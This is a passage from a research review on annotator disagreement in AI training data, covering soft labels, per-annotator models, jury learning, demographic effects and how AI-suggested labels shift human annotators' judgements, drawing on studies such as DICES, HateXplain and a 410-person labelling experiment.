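|---|---|
| Each label, with a code for the annotator | Seeing whether the same people disagree repeatedly |
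| Confidence, and answers such as "none of these" | Telling firm views from guesses |
| Reasons, as text or highlighted words | Finding misreadings |
| Relevant background | Seeing whose views are missing |
| Instructions, pay, time taken and annotators removed | Judging the quality of the work |
| AI help: what the annotator saw, when, and from which model and prompt | Knowing whether the judgement was independent |

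The last row matters because a dataset can keep each annotator's label even if the annotators didn't judge independently. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, that people who check machine labels tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. If the team didn't record which annotators saw which suggestions, nobody can correct for this later.

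*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets on what makes an argument good, a question on which people can reasonably differ. Only 24 kept individual labels, and 45 gave no information about the annotators' attributes. In three, the creators had excluded annotators for being inconsistent with their colleagues, which removed some of the disagreement before anyone could study it.

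A standard format would help teams record annotators' backgrounds. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics. But detailed background information can make annotators identifiable, so a team should collect only what it will use and let people decline to answer.

### Three datasets

| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | Background available |
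|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | Gender, age group, race or ethnicity |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 60–70 | The same, for people in India and the United States |
| MuDAS | 6,731 YouTube comments | 3 | Country, gender, age range |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | 3 | No demographic information |

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part dataset on chatbot safety, built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Annotators said whether each conversation contained problems such as harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation, and could answer "unsure". For the smaller part, the team recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. It then removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every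 conversation the same label.

DICES also shows why one measure of agreement isn't enough to compare groups. Latine annotators agreed with each other most by a standard reliability measure, but White annotators agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues measured how many people in each group gave the group's most popular answer.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) presents MuDAS, a dataset of comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. Bazaid and Zubiaga used an AI model to find comments that were likely to be sexist, but never showed the annotators its predictions. The three annotators disagreed on 34.1 per cent of the comments.

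HateXplain, an older and widely used dataset, has the labels "hateful", "offensive" and "normal". Its annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their label.

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling more items and using more annotators per item. The 36,400 judgements in DICES-350 (one per person per conversation) would cover about 12,000 items with three annotators each. But three people often don't reflect how a larger group divides. Suppose 60 per cent of all suitable annotators would call a post hateful. Three chosen at random will all agree 28 per cent of the time, so their labels will show no split. In 35 per cent of cases, their majority will say "not hateful", although most of the larger group would say "hateful".

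### From ten labels to a model

Ten annotators now label the post about shouting at the housing minister whenever she eats out, without seeing an AI suggestion. Six, including Ana, choose "harassment", and four, including Ben, choose "not harassment". Developers could use these labels in at least four ways.

**Majority vote.** The post gets the label "harassment", so the model's target probability for that label is 1. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the target. If *t* is the target for "harassment" and *q* is the model's probability, the penalty for one post is:

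L = −*t* ln *q* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *q*)

With *t* = 1, this is −ln *q*, which keeps falling as *q* rises towards 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about a post whose annotators split six to four.

With a soft label, the target is the annotators' distribution, so *t* = 0.6. The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), equals zero.

| Model's probability of "harassment" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
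|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

A developer whose software accepts only one label per example can get the same average penalty by putting ten copies of the post in the training set, six labelled "harassment" and four "not harassment".

A soft label doesn't record which annotators chose which answer, or how sure they were. Ten annotators who are all torn might produce the same label of 0.6 as six who are sure of one answer and four who are sure of the other. Researchers also can't tell from the label alone whether the four in the minority are the same four who dissent on every post about politicians.

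To keep each annotator's judgement, the model can have a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each person. Ana's labels train Ana's output, Ben's train Ben's, and all ten people's labels train the shared part. Given a new post, the model predicts ten labels. If the developer averages them, they get something like a soft label again, so the separate outputs are most useful when someone looks at them individually.

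This design gets unwieldy when there are thousands of annotators and each has labelled only a few items. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes models that instead represent each annotator by a list of numbers learned from that person's labels. People who label alike end up with similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's.

In **jury learning**, a model uses the text and each annotator's past labels and demographic traits to predict how that annotator would vote. The developer then chooses a jury, whose predicted votes determine the output. Suppose two of the ten annotators have held public office and both chose "harassment", while the other eight split evenly. If the model's predictions follow that pattern, a jury with half its seats held by former officials would give "harassment" 75 per cent of the vote, and a jury with no former officials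 would give it 50 per cent.

Jury learning requires an explicit choice of whose views count, whereas in a majority vote this depends on who happened to be recruited. The person choosing the jury still needs a reason for the choice, which the data can't provide. The predictions can also be weak. In this example, the model would be basing its predictions about former officials on only two of them.

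### What majority voting did to HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where HateXplain's annotators disagree and what happens to models trained on their labels. Annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the posts in the training set. They also disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and for 405 of these (42.6 per cent), nobody chose "normal" and annotators differed only over "hateful" or "offensive". The researchers attribute this to people setting different thresholds for when offence becomes hatred.

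Annotators split on 67.9 per cent of the posts labelled offensive, compared with 50.5 per cent of the hateful ones and 35.5 per cent of the normal ones. Some of the higher rate for offensive posts is expected, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and annotators who disagree with it can choose a milder or a harsher one. In more than half of the split posts, at least one person chose "normal", so annotators often also disagreed about whether a post was objectionable at all.

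To check whether annotators who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive" had misread the posts, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words each had highlighted. In 58.2 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap makes it less likely that one annotator had overlooked the relevant passage, but it doesn't rule out carelessness, since someone skimming a short post would probably highlight the slur too.

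The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged the predictions from those outputs.

| | Majority label | Soft label | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
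| Accuracy, split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, split posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a post split between hateful and offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method doesn't solve the problem and that teams need to change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures only weakly support this. Accuracy seems to mean matching the majority label, so a prediction that matches the minority label counts as wrong, even if three other annotators would have chosen that label. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the separate outputs also removes much of the information those outputs were supposed to keep. They suggest jury learning as a better test, but HateXplain lacks the demographic data for it.

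The confidence figures are more useful. When the model trained on majority labels got one of these posts wrong, it gave its answer a probability of 0.71 on average. A moderator who saw that number would have little reason to suspect that the annotators had disagreed. The other two models were less confident in their mistakes, which is preferable when annotators disagree.

The main limit is that HateXplain has only three annotators per post. A two-to-one split could come from different thresholds for hate or from one person misreading the post, and three labels are too few to tell which. It is also unknown whether the outvoted annotators share a background or values, so the "minority values" in the paper's title are an interpretation.

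One proposal is to replace "offensive" and "hateful" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which Muhumuza and colleagues expect to reduce disagreement at the boundary. But Xu and Jurgens cite research in which finer scales increased variation between annotators, so this may not work. A scale might still be worth having, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is easier to interpret than the difference between "offensive" and "hateful".

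MuDAS allows a fairer test of soft labels, because Bazaid and Zubiaga also measured how close each model's prediction came to the share of annotators who had called a comment sexist. They compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on majority labels in eight cases. Soft labels brought predictions closer to that share in seven of the eight on comments that had split the annotators, but moved them further away in six of the eight on unanimous comments. Soft labels hardly changed how well the models predicted the majority label.

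Training with soft labels made the models less certain, but often about the wrong comments. None of the models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested could reliably identify the comments on which annotators had disagreed. Platforms can't yet rely on this kind of training to find disputed comments for human review.

### Whose answers the models predict well

A model that predicts individuals' labels might still do badly for people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They hid some of each dataset's labels, had the algorithms predict them, and compared the errors for different annotators. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range.

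Annotators who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in average squared error, or 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical miss of 20 points, for example, would rise to about 25. The number of labels a person had contributed made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers.

This is a problem for perspectivism, whose supporters want models to represent minority views. But an annotator may disagree with others because they hold a consistent minority view or because they click at random. With enough examples, the algorithm should be able to predict the first kind of annotator but not the second. The study doesn't separate the two, so some of the extra error may come from careless work. Having annotators label the same items more than once would help to tell them apart.

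Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement among annotators. That would probably raise prediction scores, but in a project meant to collect opinions, it would do so by removing the differences the model was supposed to learn. The study is correlational, and it didn't test large language models or algorithms that use demographic information.

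### How much of the variation is noise?

Critics of perspectivism can point out that annotators often contradict themselves. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment on offensive language, most of the disagreement could have come from annotators who were unsure or inattentive. A model trained to reproduce every label would then learn a good deal of noise. Basile and colleagues themselves list separating subjectivity from error as an unsolved problem.

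A team that keeps each annotator's labels can still remove careless annotators later, as the DICES team did, but nobody can recover the individual votes from a majority label. The amount of noise in the labels also varies. The MuDAS annotators were right on 98.3 per cent of hidden test comments with clear answers, and when they saw a comment a second time, they gave it the same label 93.4 per cent of the time.

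These figures can be roughly compared with Abercrombie and colleagues' results. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two MuDAS annotators disagreed on average on about 23 per cent of comments. Individual annotators contradicted themselves on 6.6 per cent of the comments they saw twice. The simple model used earlier for offensive language subtracts the second rate from the first, which leaves about 16 points for lasting differences between people, compared with 6 in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment. The estimate rests on only 96 repeated comments and would be too high if those comments were unusually clear.

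One Moroccan annotator labelled 33 per cent of all comments sexist and another 55 per cent, although both did well on the clear cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga think the two annotators may have had different thresholds, but note that clear cases can't test an annotator's threshold.

### What demographic traits explain

A second criticism is that demographic traits explain little of how people label. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied tweets that six people each had labelled as sexist or not, and report that demographic factors account for only 8 per cent of the variance. But their own results don't support that figure. Their statistical model divides the variation as follows:

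| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Differences between individual annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Difference between languages | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The 8 per cent is the residual, whose variance in a logistic model like this one is always π²/3, or about 3.29. Demographic traits enter the model separately, as average effects, and have no row in the breakdown. So the 8 per cent doesn't measure their influence, and their true share could be larger or smaller.

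The large share for tweets is also less decisive than it looks, because it depends on which tweets are in the dataset. If the researchers had added thousands of obviously harmless tweets, the share would probably have gone up without any annotator changing their mind about a disputed one.

The 13 per cent for individual annotators remains after the model accounts for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. People with the same recorded traits still label differently, which is a good reason to keep individual labels and suggests that demographic group is a poor predictor of a person's judgement. Mohammadi and colleagues also told language models to answer as someone with a given set of traits. This brought little or no improvement, and it reduced one model's accuracy on Spanish tweets from 64 to 58 per cent.

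Xu and Jurgens find that the influence of identity depends on the task. For instance, it matters more for judging toxicity than for judging whether two words have similar meanings. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average.

### Why single identity categories mislead

An average for a demographic group can misrepresent smaller groups within it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, being Black is associated with a higher chance of labelling a tweet sexist, and living in Africa with a lower one. If a white annotator in Europe has a 50 per cent chance of calling a particular tweet sexist, the model's estimates imply a chance of 85 per cent for an otherwise similar Black annotator in Europe, about 5 per cent for a white annotator in Africa, and 24 per cent for a Black annotator in Africa. A dataset that recorded only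 ethnicity would give a misleading picture of Black annotators in both places.

Sirotkina similarly criticises perspectivist datasets, most of which record identities one at a time. Her project collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 adults in the United States and compares groups such as Democratic women and Republican men. The traits that divide raters vary by image. Raters might split by party but not by age on a given image, so a team that chose a single trait in advance could easily miss the disagreement.

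Recording more traits helps, but dividing annotators by each added trait soon makes the groups very small. The 12 combinations of age and ethnicity planned for DICES-350 would have averaged fewer than nine of its 104 remaining annotators, and dividing them again by political party would have left an average of four or five. Aroyo and colleagues accept that their categories simplify the population, and treat the categories as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly.

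A team may do better to ask annotators about the disputed question itself. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people's moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did. For the post about the housing minister, the team could ask whether politicians should have to put up with protesters when they are off duty. The answers would probably explain more of the six-to-four split than the annotators' age or ethnicity would. The team should ask before anyone labels the post or sees an AI's explanation of it, because people may otherwise adjust their stated principles to fit the label they just gave.

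## What happens when annotators see a suggested label

Six of the ten annotators chose "harassment" for the post about the housing minister without seeing an AI suggestion. If "Suggested label: harassment" had appeared below the post, some of the other four might have chosen it too. A team needs an unassisted baseline to find out how many. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that included one.

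### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder and colleagues preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from recorded small-group conversations. New York residents had talked in 2022 about the help they found during the pandemic and how they decided whether to get the COVID-19 vaccine. Boston residents had talked in 2021 about life in the city before a mayoral election. Community partners had written a codebook of themes and definitions for each city. New York's had 20 themes, such as "family and friends" as an influence on health decisions, and Boston's had 41.

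Annotators spent at least three minutes reading the codebook, then went through about 20 excerpts, each roughly a paragraph long, and ticked every theme that applied. Schroeder and colleagues used 200 excerpts from each city, and five people in each of seven groups labelled each excerpt. Nobody worked in more than one group.

| City | What annotators saw | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
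| New York | No suggestions | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4's themes as text, headed "Suggested tags" | 78.0 |
| New York | The same text, headed "Suggested tags from AI" | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4's themes already highlighted on the form | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama's themes as text | 91.1 |
| Boston | No suggestions | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4's themes as text | 84.4 |

No group saw an explanation, so the experiment measures the effect of labels alone. The models were a late 2023 version of GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, both far weaker than current models. Annotators might follow a current model's suggestions more often, and they might be right to do so.

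### How far the labels moved

Schroeder and colleagues measured overlap, the share of the AI's suggested themes that the annotators also chose. A theme counted as chosen if at least three of an excerpt's five annotators ticked it, and the researchers repeated the calculation with stricter thresholds. The table gives the results for New York, and its middle column covers all three ways of presenting GPT-4's suggestions.

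| Votes needed | Overlap with GPT-4, no suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4, GPT-4's suggestions shown | Overlap with Llama, Llama's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Voting makes the change look larger than it was for individual annotators. If every annotator had the same chance of ticking each suggested theme, and that chance rose from 45 to 70 per cent, the share of themes with at least three votes would rise from 41 to 84 per cent, which is close to the observed change. These figures are only illustrative, because real themes differ in how obvious they are. But most projects use majority labels, so the larger change ends up in their datasets.

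Another weakness of overlap is that someone who ticked every box would score 100 per cent. But extra ticking can't explain the whole result, because F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises surplus themes as well as missing ones, also rose sharply. A model tested on labels it helped to produce will therefore look better than it is.

The shift could change what a reader learns from the conversations. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives in vaccine decisions. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second. A health department using the second set of labels to plan a vaccination campaign might reasonably put more effort into publishing evidence.

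Annotators liked the suggestions, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2. In New York, all the assisted groups also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. Performance on comprehension checks did not change significantly, and annotators across all groups failed 11.6 per cent of them. This is some evidence that people with suggestions kept reading the excerpts, but it is limited because Schroeder and colleagues had picked checks on which nearly everyone agreed in a trial. On each of the four New York checks, 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed. An annotator could pass these checks and still accept whatever the AI suggested on harder excerpts.

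Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, suggestions saved no time. The assisted groups averaged 12 to 37 seconds longer per excerpt than the unassisted group in the same city. They also had to rate the suggestions for each excerpt, which explains some, possibly all, of the difference.

### Four explanations for uptake

Annotators might follow suggestions for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply to the same person.

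| Mechanism | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The suggestion becomes the starting point for the annotator's judgement, whatever its source | Arbitrary suggestions also attract labels, and prominent ones attract more |
| Deference to the machine | The annotator assumes that the AI knows better | Uptake depends on whether people know the suggestion came from an AI, and on how far they trust AI |
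| Saving effort | Accepting a suggestion is less work than judging the item | Annotators finish sooner, and uptake rises when rejecting a suggestion takes more work |
| Learning the task | The suggestion teaches the annotator what a theme covers, or is a reminder that it exists | Annotators apply the theme in the same way on later items that have no suggestion |

It matters which of these is happening, because annotators are meant to learn the codebook better, but those who defer or save effort are submitting the AI's label as their own judgment.

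Schroeder and colleagues directly tested one prediction about deference by varying how they presented GPT-4's suggestions. Overlap was between 81 and 87 per cent in every version, so adding the words "from AI" can't have made much difference. Annotators also rated the suggestions about equally helpful. However, people who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a computer produced them, or may have assumed that the researchers did and deferred to them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a special effect of the word "AI" than against deference in general.

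The timings count against the simplest effort-saving explanation, that people click on the suggestion and move on. The results from the group with highlighted themes fit a subtler version, because those annotators could accept a suggestion by leaving it alone. Their overlap at the strictest threshold was 38 per cent, compared with 8 per cent without suggestions. Anchoring would also explain the higher overlap, because a coloured highlight is harder to ignore than a line of text. Nobody saw arbitrary suggestions, which would have tested anchoring more directly.

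Annotators felt they understood the task better, which could be because they had learned something or because an AI agreed with them. The experiment had no later round without suggestions, so it can't show whether they learned.

### A task with an answer key

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested some of these predictions on a task for which experts had already established the right answers. The 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. ("Scope" refers to where emissions come from, such as a company's own operations or the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves to control the errors.

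The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the rest only had to mark it incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions in random order, four of which were wrong.

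People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right figure, as we would expect if they were trying to save effort. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so accuracy was similar, at 66 per cent in one group and 68 per cent in the other. A fuller statistical analysis found no clear difference. The bonus had no measurable effect, which suggests either that most participants were already trying or that 75 pence for the top tenth was too little to matter.

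The evidence on deference is mixed. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those with a favourable attitude missed more of the AI's errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, since Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random. When the first three suggestions were wrong, participants did not become noticeably more suspicious of the other seven. If participants were deferring to the AI, their deference probably came from beliefs they already had and depended little on how well the AI performed.

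How well people checked a suggestion depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or scope, but only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. Besides accepting wrong suggestions, they also misjudged a correct one about the company BlackBerry, which required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent judged it correctly. Labelling "hateful" or "fair" resembles these conceptual cases more than spotting a misspelt number.

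Beck and colleagues describe participants who favoured automation as over-relying on the AI, but their experiment can't quite establish this, because it had no group without suggestions. A participant who accepted a wrong figure might have chosen the same figure alone. In the notation used earlier, the experiment records the AI's suggestion *a*, the final answer *f* and the correct answer *y*, but not *u*, the answer the person would have given unaided. Schroeder and colleagues can estimate *u* from their unassisted group, but they have no correct answer *y*.

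In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate and answered again. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so over-reliance occurred in about 7 per cent of assessments. The effect was much smaller than among the New York annotators, but the experts had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They also had professional training, which most people hired online to apply an unfamiliar codebook lack.

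For a contested concept, a team would see only the 67 switches.

### When the suggestions stop

The clearest sign of learning would be that annotators keep labelling as the AI did after its suggestions are removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports this effect with an AI that made systematic errors. People sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis with the AI's help, then did the same task alone and repeated its errors. They had learned these errors from the AI. Anchoring on a visible suggestion can't explain the result, because no suggestions were shown when they worked alone.

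*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) showed in follow-up experiments that deference matters too. Students told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less, and picked up less of its bias, than those told it was right 80 per cent of the time. The two descriptions are equivalent, so only the students' impression of the AI can have differed. In another experiment, people with AI help made more errors than people who worked alone, even after a warning.

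The images contained cells of two colours, and participants only had to judge which colour was more common. Real annotation is less clear-cut. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) gave a model's suggestions to experts who were marking up reasoning in texts from two fields, one of them medicine. The experts' labels moved towards the model's in both fields. After the suggestions stopped, the shift persisted in the medical texts but faded in the other field.

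Lasting effects of this kind can make a comparison misleading. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which built a dataset of hateful posts combining images and text, tested whether hints from a model had biased its annotators. The same annotators labelled 500 new posts without hints, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect, but the annotators had already worked with them and may have absorbed the model's way of labelling. Kappa also measures only how much annotators agree with each other, so it can stay the same while everyone's labels move in the same direction.

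### Video labels and a consensus that includes the AI

*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) found that suggestions saved time and did not distort judgement, which is nearly the opposite of what Schroeder and colleagues concluded. Eighteen volunteers from a university divided videos into segments and marked each segment "normal" or "abnormal". The guide defined abnormal events as criminal, accidental or catastrophic, but it was often unclear from the footage what was happening and when it began. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five for which a model had already proposed segments and labels.

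With suggestions, the average time per video fell by 23 per cent, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72 per cent of the volunteers were faster. This is compatible with the New York and Boston results. A proposed segment removes much of the fiddly work of marking starts and ends on a timeline, whereas ticking a box takes a moment with or without help. Grammar annotation, in which people draw the structure of a sentence, shows a similar saving. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators who started from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as those who corrected a program's output.

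The claim about distortion is weaker. The videos had no answer key, so Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with a consensus of the six people who labelled the same video. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Assisted labels scored 0.64 and unassisted labels 0.63. The researchers took this as evidence that people had checked the suggestions and kept to the group's natural judgement.

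But three of the six votes in each consensus came from people who had seen the AI's suggestions. If the suggestions changed those votes, they also changed the standard used to score both groups. Suppose all three unassisted annotators label a stretch of video "normal" and all three assisted annotators follow the AI in labeling it "abnormal". If such ties are equally likely to go either way, each group matches the consensus half the time. The two groups would then get equal scores even though the AI had changed all three assisted annotators' labels.

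Adjusted mutual information is also poor at detecting changed labels, because it compares only how two people group the moments of a video, regardless of what they call the groups. Two annotators who cut a video at the same points but gave every segment opposite labels would get a perfect score.

Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that assisted annotators agreed with each other more (0.67 against 0.62), and interpreted this as less random variation in where people placed the boundaries. They may well be right. Annotators rarely disagree on principle about whether a fight starts at second 14 or second 16, so a suggestion that gets everyone to choose 15 does little harm. But the same increase could come from people accepting the AI's suggestion about whether the fight was abnormal, which would be more concerning.

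*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), a newer and more careful version, calls the experiment a pilot, treats the consensus as a diagnostic instead of the truth, and concludes only that there was no large overall shift away from it. It also defines separate measures for boundaries and labels, and for how often people accept a segment unchanged, move its edges or relabel it. However, the consensus still includes all six annotators. A better standard would use only unassisted votes and leave out the vote of the person being scored. That standard would be rough with three unassisted people per video, so the experiment would need more of them.

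### The case for suggestions

The New York annotators' labels became much closer to GPT-4's, but they may also have become more accurate. Someone who has spent a few minutes with a codebook has to keep 20 or 41 themes in mind while reading a rambling paragraph, and can easily miss one. If three of five people miss the same theme, the majority label omits it. In the trial before the main experiment, agreement between annotators was low to medium, depending on the theme. A model checks the whole list every time. If so, in at least some of the 15 additional excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data", the speaker really had mentioned data and most unassisted annotators had overlooked it.

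Models find labels that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, and a language model caught omissions in the large first round. For example, annotators had not labelled the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as spoken by a vegetarian. *WhoSaidIt* still showed people the model's output only after they had made their own judgement, to avoid anchoring them.

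The New York codebook was also confusing in places. For the theme "reducing barriers", the question on the form was about positive roles of community organisations, but the codebook's definition covers any barrier to a person's health decisions, and its example is someone whose doctor didn't listen. An annotator who followed the form would tick this theme for almost the opposite reason to one who followed the definition. GPT-4 had the definitions in its prompt and may have followed them more literally, which could explain why its labels for this theme had an F1 of only 0.32 against the unassisted majority. If so, the annotators' problem was ambiguity, and a suggested label could have helped them apply the written definition. Correcting the form would also have helped, and would have left no doubt about whose reading they were adopting.

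Other evidence that models label more consistently than people should be read with care. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a model and two people labelled the emotions that Polish texts might evoke. Repeated runs of the model agreed at 0.925 on a measure of shared positive labels, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.791. The model was being compared with itself, though, so the closer human comparison would be one person labelling the same texts twice. The two people also worked from the model's labels for most of the project. When they tried labelling without them, the work took about 50 per cent longer and agreement fell slightly, so the team went back to the assisted procedure. That choice is sensible if the goals are speed and agreement, but neither shows whether the labels reflect the people's view of the emotions or the model's.

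A model's labels may also be less consistent than they appear. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that labels on interpretive tasks changed substantially when researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. A team that uses only one prompt never sees this variation, and all its annotators receive suggestions that depend on that prompt's wording.

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the majority label of unassisted annotators (0.47 and 0.44). The models may have agreed because both applied the codebook correctly, which would favor using their suggestions, or because they share a conception acquired from similar training data. For the theme "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 against the unassisted majority was 0.20, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have interpreted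 the theme differently from the annotators.

At least one of GPT-4's suggestions looks like a mistake. In an excerpt that Schroeder and colleagues use to illustrate the form, a speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and for helping people get jobs. GPT-4 suggested "employers", a theme for workplaces that influence someone's health decisions, but the excerpt mentions no health decision. One example can't show how often this happened, but it shows that the model didn't always follow the definitions more closely than people would. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on a range of tasks. They found that the quality of GPT-4's labels was generally high but varied widely, even between tasks on the same dataset. Good performance on one theme is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 will do well on another.

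Studies conflict on whether suggested labels lower quality, even for grammar, where answers are more settled. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* found that starting from a program's output did not lower quality. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), labels that people made by editing a program's output were of lower quality than labels based on human work.

### Evidence that would decide

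The community workers who wrote the New York codebook and used it to label quotes from the conversations could settle part of the question. Researchers could ask them to label the excerpts on which the assisted and unassisted majorities differ, without showing them either group's labels or GPT-4's. If the community workers found that speakers in most of the additional excerpts had based their decisions on data, the unassisted annotators had missed those cases and the suggestions corrected the mistake. If they mostly disagreed with GPT-4, the suggestions introduced errors. If they were divided and remained so after discussing the definition, the theme itself is in dispute, and the suggestions gave one side a majority.

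This test suits prescriptive projects. A descriptive project collects people's own opinions, so it has no author to consult.

To find out why annotators follow suggestions, researchers would have to vary what the AI suggests. One group could see labels that a model produced under the project's definition, a second could see labels produced under a rival definition, and a third could see none. If annotators judge the suggestions on their merits, the first group should accept more of them than the second. If both groups accept them equally often, they are anchoring, deferring or saving effort, or they can't tell the definitions apart. Adding a few arbitrary suggestions would help isolate anchoring, and telling some annotators that the suggestions came from a colleague would help isolate deference to the machine. All the groups would then label more excerpts unaided. Any remaining difference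 between the first two groups would reflect what they had learned the theme to mean.

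## What explanations add to a suggested label

The New York and Boston annotators saw only the models' labels. An annotation tool can also show an explanation, either in a few sentences or by highlighting words in the item. The explanation is meant to help people accept the AI's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. Whether it does depends partly on what it contains.

### Evidence, conceptions and arguments

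Suppose the four annotators who chose "not harassment" for the post about the housing minister now see "Suggested label: harassment". An explanation could add three things to that label.

An explanation could point to evidence, for example that the post is about the minister's meals out and not her work. An annotator who skimmed the post and took it for a complaint about housing policy may have missed this, and can confirm it by rereading the post.

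An explanation could state the conception behind the label, for example that harassment includes urging people to confront a particular person, even a public official. Ben, an annotator who thinks shouting at ministers is a normal form of protest, then knows why the AI's label differs from his. If he is supposed to apply the project's guidelines, he can check whether they contain such a rule. If the project wants his own opinion, he can disregard the AI's conception.

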